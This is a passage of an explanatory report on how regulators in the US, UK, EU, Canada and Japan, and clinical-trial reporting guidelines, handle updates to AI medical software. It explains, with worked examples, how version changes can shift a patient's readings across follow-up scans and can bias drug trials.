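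Some updates apply only to certain hospitals. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings and releases the new model only at the sites it suits. The labelling should describe such local modifications. If a measurement program were updated this way, two hospitals with the same product could get different readings from the same scan, and a patient who moved between them would have a break in the record even if neither hospital had recently installed an update. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, including models that keep learning during use, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates. A yearly release number would not identify the version of a model that keeps learning, because the model might change between any two appointments.

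Question 4.c.5 is whether users can read the new labelling before an update or decline it. Declining would let a clinic finish a follow-up study on the old version. Question 4.d.9 is whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for rolling an update back. Rollback protects patients from a faulty release, but it adds a second break to their records. If a patient has scans in January on version 1, in June on version 2 and in December on version 1 again, the January and December readings are comparable with each other but not with the June reading.

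### Changes that need neither a plan nor an application

Many updates require neither a plan nor an application. For a 510(k) device, this applies to changes that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness and do not involve a major change in intended use. The manufacturer documents these changes in its own records. For a device with premarket approval, the manufacturer must also mention such changes in periodic reports to the FDA.

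The manufacturer first judges which changes are significant. It might reasonably classify a routine operating-system update as minor after checking that the software still works. But in the comparison by Gronenschild and colleagues, such an update changed individual FreeSurfer volumes by several percent and left the averages almost the same. A test of average accuracy could therefore miss the error, and the hospital might never learn that the software had changed.

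### An update that used a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a predetermined change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA, describe the update to version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the CT scan, while version 2 adds a second model that also uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can forcefully breathe out.

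The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom the program cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Positive results in total | 63 | 63 |

The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of patients and different results for the other 10. Five patients changed from positive to negative and five from negative to positive, so both versions produced the same number of positive results. The counts imply that 8 of the 10 changes corrected an error and 2 introduced one. Of the 222 patients whom version 1 classified correctly, version 2 also classified 220 correctly, a compatibility of 0.99.

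This disruption is small, but the plan would have allowed a larger one. The protocol required evidence that sensitivity and specificity had not fallen by 10 percentage points or more. Given the study's precision, version 2 would have passed even with a measured sensitivity 5 points lower than version 1's. Reusing the patients from the original trial made the comparison precise, but a manufacturer that reuses a test set for many updates may gradually adapt its model to those patients. In question 1.d.3 of its appendix, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent this.

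Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report that version 2 uses the old CT-only model when a patient's forced vital capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. A patient who had a breathing test before one scan but not before the next would therefore get results from two different models, both labelled version 2. This matters less for Fibresolve, which helps with diagnosis and does not measure yearly change. If a program tracks disease, its report would need to show which model produced each reading.

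### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The team called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and said that the barriers to using the plans remain unidentified, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

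Of the authorised plans, 74% reported how the manufacturer would notify users of changes. Among those, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, 33% on a notice in the program's interface, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Just over half used at least two of these. An interface notice is the most likely to reach someone reading a result, but only about a quarter of all the plans reported one, and a neurologist who reads the finished report in the hospital's archive without opening the program would not see it.

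*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a scoping review of clearances up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It scored the public documentation of each plan against eight items based on the FDA's guidance. The scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary differed, and the reviewers had to resolve the difference by hand.

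The public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the summaries. But a hospital choosing a product sees only the public documents and cannot tell from them how often the model is likely to change or what would prompt it.

### Whether the guidance is enough

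The guidance suits devices whose results people use only once. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that moves chest X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue if a feeding tube seems misplaced. Because nobody compares its score with last year's, doctors only need to know whether the new version finds misplaced tubes at least as reliably as the old one, which the recommended tests measure.

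There are also good reasons not to require agreement between versions. The updated calcium program in Cleveland disagreed with its predecessor partly because it recognised stents, and a strict limit on disagreement could have blocked that improvement. Extra requirements might also discourage manufacturers from using plans, which only about one AI device in twenty has. And the FDA can already ask for more evidence when a device needs it. For example, its reviewers could press a manufacturer on question 4.c.9 if the product is meant to measure brain shrinkage.

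These arguments are weaker against a requirement to report the shift. A manufacturer could release a more accurate version that reads 1.6% lower, provided it published that figure, how much the shift varies between patients, and any differences between groups. Hospitals could then decide whether to convert old readings, rerun scans or take new baselines. The extra cost would be small, because the manufacturer already has both versions and a set of test scans. A hospital often lacks enough suitable scans and the old version, particularly if the program runs on the manufacturer's servers.

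Relying on reviewers to ask for the comparison is also risky. The FDA's skin-lesion example describes only a performance test, even though the device measures change over time. If the FDA omits the comparison from its own example, a manufacturer could easily overlook it too.

The guidance leaves out a necessary test for devices that doctors use to follow patients. The FDA could fill most of this gap by moving question 4.c.9 from the appendix into its main recommendations for those devices and asking for the measured shift between versions. Scanner upgrades and changes that manufacturers consider minor would still need separate checks.

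Other regulatory limits would remain. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European law that draws on American experience, points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies for authorization. The FDA's database of adverse events does not make up for this limit, because a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*. A shift between versions that made a stable patient look worse would probably be even harder to find there, because the new version might perform better by every measure the manufacturer uses.

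### The refusal to exempt radiology software

In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered programs that detect or help diagnose disease in images and programs that put urgent cases first. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already had a clearance for a type of software could have sold further products of that type without another review if it met conditions on monitoring, transparency and training. The company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that regulation is holding back tools that could help with a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033.

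The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would go beyond small modifications and let entirely new products into clinics without review. The FDA refused the petition in a letter dated April 1, 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The agency also argued that an earlier clearance does not prove that a manufacturer is good at developing such software. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency pointed manufacturers to change control plans as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims.

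The decision keeps an outside check on how manufacturers test significant updates to this software. An exemption could have let a company replace a cleared program with a new one under its own monitoring. With a plan, the FDA at least sees the tests and pass marks in advance, although it might not ask whether a patient's old and new scores are comparable.

### Generative AI and updates by outside suppliers

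Existing plans are harder to apply when a device relies on another company's generative AI model. For example, a medical company might sell a program that uses a general-purpose language model to compare two scan reports and summarise the change. The supplier can update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the medical company then has to find out whether its own device has changed, as a hospital does after a silent update.

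On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, with 26 questions, and invited comments. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It identifies three sources of change, which are the device maker's own updates or retraining, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the supplier of the underlying model (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA is considering ways to handle these changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's internal records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Change control plans are one possible mechanism.

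For a device that relies on a supplier's model, a predetermined change control plan could work only if the device maker controls when a new version reaches patients. The maker needs time to run stored cases through both versions, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available. Otherwise the maker may discover an update after the old version is gone. The weakest option for a hospital would be for the maker to record the update only internally, because the hospital might then see neither the date of the change nor its effect.

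The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring could reveal harms that no test before release would catch. But it would detect a version shift slowly, so a manufacturer would still need to run stored cases through the old and new models.

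## Change-control rules in other countries and in clinical trials

A manufacturer that sells the same program in several countries may need each country's regulator to approve an update. The approvals can come months apart, so hospitals in Boston, London and Berlin may run different versions in the same week. Regulators have begun to agree on how manufacturers should plan updates, but their rules offer little guidance to doctors who compare readings from two versions.

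### International principles

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five principles for planning changes to medical devices that use machine learning. The MHRA published them as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). A plan should cover only specific changes within the device's intended use. Risk should guide its design, evidence should support it, users should know about it, and the manufacturer should manage it throughout the device's life. The manufacturer also needs a way to detect and reverse a change that fails its tests. The regulators suggest, under the transparency principle, describing the device before and after each change. The description need not include how much the change shifts the reading of a patient whose condition has stayed the same.

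The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators try to align their rules, adopted the same five principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Its plan has the same three parts as the American one. The document applies only to software, whereas the FDA can also accept plans for other changes to devices (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The IMDRF document is not binding, and each country decides whether to accept plans at all.

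As in the United States, the manufacturer withholds an update that fails the plan's tests, and the labelling covers only changes already made. IMDRF wants the pass marks to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. It also wants manufacturers to monitor cumulative changes and, where possible, assess their combined effect. Users may need only a release notice if an update hardly affects their work, but they may need warning before a major change.

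IMDRF does not mention comparing one patient's readings across versions, but one of its recommendations could cover this. It recommends that tests of a change also confirm that the software still meets any requirement the change might have affected unintentionally. Suppose a brain-volume program was authorised with the claim that it can detect a 1.4% loss between yearly scans. If an update lowers readings by 1.6%, that claim no longer holds for any patient whose two scans were measured with different versions, so a regulator could treat the shift as a failed test. The manufacturer could reply that the claim applies only to scans measured with a single version. The IMDRF text does not settle the point, so a regulator that wants the comparison would do better to request it explicitly.

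### The United Kingdom

British law does not yet provide for change control plans, although the MHRA supports their use. Under the current rules, even a limited change may require a new assessment. To explore how plans might work, the agency held a workshop on February 11, 2026 as part of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that regulators, clinicians, academics and companies discussed possible changes to three real products and tried out a draft flowchart for deciding which changes are significant. Nobody updated a device or measured its output, although the agency calls the event a simulation. The results are the participants' opinions, not MHRA policy.

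The flowchart considers the device's intended purpose first, then the change to the product or model, and finally the impact. Participants thought the size of a technical change was a poor guide to its significance. Shifting a decimal point, for instance, takes little work but could mislead a user. They agreed strongly that a series of minor updates can amount to a significant change, but were unsure when the accumulated updates should trigger a new assessment.

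One of the products, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Participants expected that a plan could usually cover refinements to the prompt, but usually not a switch to another version of the underlying model. This may be too lenient on prompts for a product that produces scores, because rewording alone changed the spread of scores in Zhang and Yang's tests. A program that graded disease severity from the same notes would therefore need its scores tested after every change to the prompt.

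The second product, DeepX AI's Dermosight, helps assess suspicious skin lesions in pharmacies. Participants were concerned that British datasets contain too few images of darker skin, and they supported plans that allow retraining to close gaps in performance between groups. This retraining is meant to change results more for some patients than for others, so the manufacturer would need to report the change for each group.

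Eye2Gene, which is still at the research stage, combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. As it covers more genes, a fixed set of test cases will represent less of what it does. Participants thought the set would have to grow with the product, but recognized that a new set could change the baseline for judging performance. Reporting results for the original cases separately would preserve the original baseline.

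The participants also said a plan should state when the manufacturer would return to an earlier version, how it would retire old versions and how it would inform users. They asked the MHRA to specify which changes should automatically trigger a notice, particularly changes that affect outputs, thresholds, interpretation or workflow. A change that lowered every brain volume by 1.6% would qualify, but the participants did not suggest that the notice give the size of the shift. They thought the plan would probably not cover changes in performance caused by something outside the product, such as a scanner upgrade. Monitoring after release or the hospital's own procedures would have to deal with those changes.

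The UK's MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on May 8 that would give plans for software changes a legal basis. According to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, a manufacturer could make the changes in an approved plan without repeated conformity assessments, the checks that a device meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer's quality system, risk management and data from use would have to support those changes. In *UK Medical Devices Reform*, Hogan Lovells expects the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026, with provisions taking effect from June 2027. A separate amendment to the government's Health Bill would create powers to license devices, but the existing regime would stay in place while the MHRA develops any new one.

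MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) summarizes draft rules that would require manufacturers to give every device a unique identifier. Hospitals would have to link that identifier to a patient only for implants. A brain-volume program could therefore get a new identifier after an update without anyone recording it beside the patient's reading. Extending the hospitals' duty to software that measures change would help doctors see where the version changed within a patient's series of readings.

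The draft would also admit software that regulators in the United States, Canada or Australia have already authorised. A British approved body, an organisation that assesses devices for the MHRA, would still check whether any foreign change control plan was appropriate. If it rejected one of the planned changes, British hospitals might have to keep a version that American hospitals had already replaced.

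### The European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For most others, including much diagnostic software, manufacturers must inform the notified body before substantially changing their quality system or the range of devices it covers. Stricter transitional rules apply to devices certified before the Regulation, which may stay on the market only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Under European guidance, a change of algorithm can count as significant.

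A modified algorithm also needs a new device identifier. The Regulation's closest rule on comparability requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy. If a program's purpose is to measure yearly brain loss, a notified body could reasonably argue that its readings must remain stable through an update. But the Regulation does not explicitly require this, and a manufacturer might test only whether readings are stable within a single version.

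The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules for medical AI that a notified body must assess. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to systems that continue to learn after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment, but they may still need approval under the Medical Devices Regulation. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that device makers now have until August 2, 2028 to meet the Act's high-risk obligations, and that they did not get the exemption from overlapping rules that machinery makers obtained.

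The AI Act also requires the instructions for use to list changes that the provider has determined in advance, whereas IMDRF recommends that labelling contain only changes already in use. A hospital planning a long follow-up study can check a list of planned changes for any that might affect its readings, but a doctor could mistake a planned improvement for one already installed. A manufacturer could reduce that risk by putting planned changes in a separate part of the instructions. Neither approach gives the hospital a measurement of how much a change shifts readings, nor does the Act's requirement for consistent accuracy.

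On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Devices Regulation that would let a manufacturer agree a predetermined change control plan with its notified body. The proposal would also end fixed five-year recertification cycles, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. That would save work, but recertification gives a notified body a regular occasion to compare a much-updated device with the one it first certified. Without it, the notified body could more easily miss a slow drift through many small updates.

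The reform is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text. Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final text.

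### Canada and Japan

In Canada, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device must apply for an amended licence before making a significant change, unless an authorised change control plan covers it. *Health Canada Machine Learning Medical Device (MLMD) Pre-Market Guidance* (Chen, 2026) dates the guidance on such plans for machine-learning devices to April 1, 2026. Canada shares the 2023 principles on what to tell users, which Health Canada's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* reproduces. These principles do not include rerunning a patient's earlier scans.

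Japan introduced its change-control procedure, IDATEN, in 2020. The manufacturer submits a change plan, and once the authorities confirm it, the manufacturer notifies them before making each planned change instead of applying for another approval. Users learn about changes that affect a device's use from its package insert. The notifications give the authorities a dated record of updates, which could help explain a jump in readings at several hospitals. The procedure focuses on whether the changed device is safe and effective and includes no separate test of whether its readings match those of the earlier version.

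### Versions in trial protocols and reports

Researchers who run clinical trials commonly follow two checklists, SPIRIT for the protocol and CONSORT for the published results. In 2020 an international group added extensions for trials of AI, called SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. The protocol should state which version of the algorithm the trial will use, and the published report should state which version it used. The explanatory notes also recommend saying whether earlier studies used the same version and, if not, what has changed.

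Stating the software version in a trial report helps readers connect a result with a product. The Swedish screening trial MASAI, for example, tested Transpara 1.7. A clinic that now uses version 2.1 needs further evidence before it can expect the same number of recalls.

If the version changes during such a trial, the treatment under study changes too. Suppose one version of a hospital warning system prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and the next prevents only 2. If each version is used for half the patients in the warning-system group, the trial's estimate will be about 6, which is wrong for both versions. Randomisation makes the comparison with ordinary care fair, but a hospital can buy only one version at a time. The trial report should therefore give the date of the update and separate results for each version, even though the smaller groups make those results less certain.

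The two extensions apply to trials that evaluate a treatment or test that includes AI, but not to drug trials that only use AI software to measure the outcome. For those drug trials, researchers have only the general checklists, under which they should report important changes to the trial's methods. A team that regards a software update as routine maintenance might not report it, even though the update can change the measured outcome as much as the drug does.

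### An update during a drug trial

In a hypothetical two-year trial of a drug against brain shrinkage in multiple sclerosis, patients on placebo lose 1.0% of their brain volume a year and those on the drug lose 0.5%, so the true losses over the trial are 2.0% and 1.0%. Version 1 of the software measures every first scan. The manufacturer then releases version 2, which gives volumes 1.6% lower for the same scan. The table shows what the researchers would find in this case and in three less favourable ones.

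| How the final scans were measured | Change on placebo | Change on the drug | Apparent benefit of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 for everyone | −2.0% | −1.0% | 1.0 point |
| Version 2 for everyone | −3.6% | −2.6% | 1.0 point |
| Version 2 for 50% of the placebo group and 80% of the drug group | −2.8% | −2.3% | 0.5 points |
| Version 2 for everyone, but it lowers readings by only 1.0% in the drug group | −3.6% | −2.0% | 1.6 points |
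| Version 1 for a placebo group from an earlier trial, version 2 for the drug group | −2.0% | −2.6% | −0.6 points |

When all the final scans fall after the update and the shift is the same in both groups, the shift cancels out of the difference between them. Randomisation keeps that difference accurate because it gives both groups the same mix of patients and, usually, the same timing of visits. The loss measured within each group is still wrong. A reader would conclude that patients on the drug lose 1.3% of their brain volume a year, when the true figure is 0.5%, and that the drug reduces the loss by 28%, when it really halves it.

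An outcome based on a cut-off can mislead even in this favourable case. Suppose the trial counts patients who lose more than 0.8% over two years, which corresponds to the proposed limit of 0.4% a year. If individual changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2%, 84% of the placebo group and 57% of the drug group would exceed the limit on version 1. If version 2 measures the final scans, the shares are 99% and 93%. The drug's apparent benefit falls from about 28 percentage points to 6 because nearly everyone now exceeds the limit. A small trial could fail to detect that difference, and its investigators could wrongly conclude that the drug does not work.

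The third row of the table shows what happens if the timing differs between groups. Side effects might delay the final visits of patients on the drug, so that more of those visits fall after the update. The problem can also arise if researchers add a new treatment halfway through a trial and compare the patients who receive it with placebo patients from the first half. If they instead compare them only with placebo patients who entered at the same time, the update affects both groups alike.

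In the fourth row, the shift depends on something the drug has changed. For example, version 2 might lower readings more in brains with new lesions, and the drug might prevent them. Randomisation made the groups alike at the start, but the treatment has made them differ by the final visit. The trial then overstates the benefit by 60%. If the shift were larger in the drug group, it would hide part of the benefit instead. Measuring the shift in healthy volunteers would not reveal either error, so the researchers need to run both versions on scans from patients in each group.

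Trials without a randomised control group have the least protection against such updates. In the last row, an effective drug appears to speed up the loss of brain tissue because the researchers compare its results with older results from version 1. Some trials in rare diseases rely on such earlier data because there are too few patients for a placebo group.

Updates can make a trial less precise without biasing it. If half of each group has its final scan on version 2, the average difference between the groups is still correct, but the shift makes individual changes more variable. Their standard deviation rises from 1.2% to about 1.4%, so the trial needs 44% more patients for the same precision. Including the version in the statistical analysis recovers most of the lost precision, as long as each group has scans from both versions.

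International trials are likely to contain such a mixture, because regulators approve updates on different dates. If researchers randomise patients separately within each hospital, an update there reaches both groups at the same time. The risk is greater when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment, because an update that reaches more hospitals in one group would look like an effect of the treatment.

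The safest way to handle a software change during a trial is to store all the scans and measure them again with one version at the end. The protocol should name that version, or a rule for choosing it, before anyone sees the results by treatment group. Decisions during the trial, such as stopping early, still depend on the readings available at the time. If a hospital cannot postpone a scanner upgrade, it still has to scan some of the trial's patients on both the old and new configurations.
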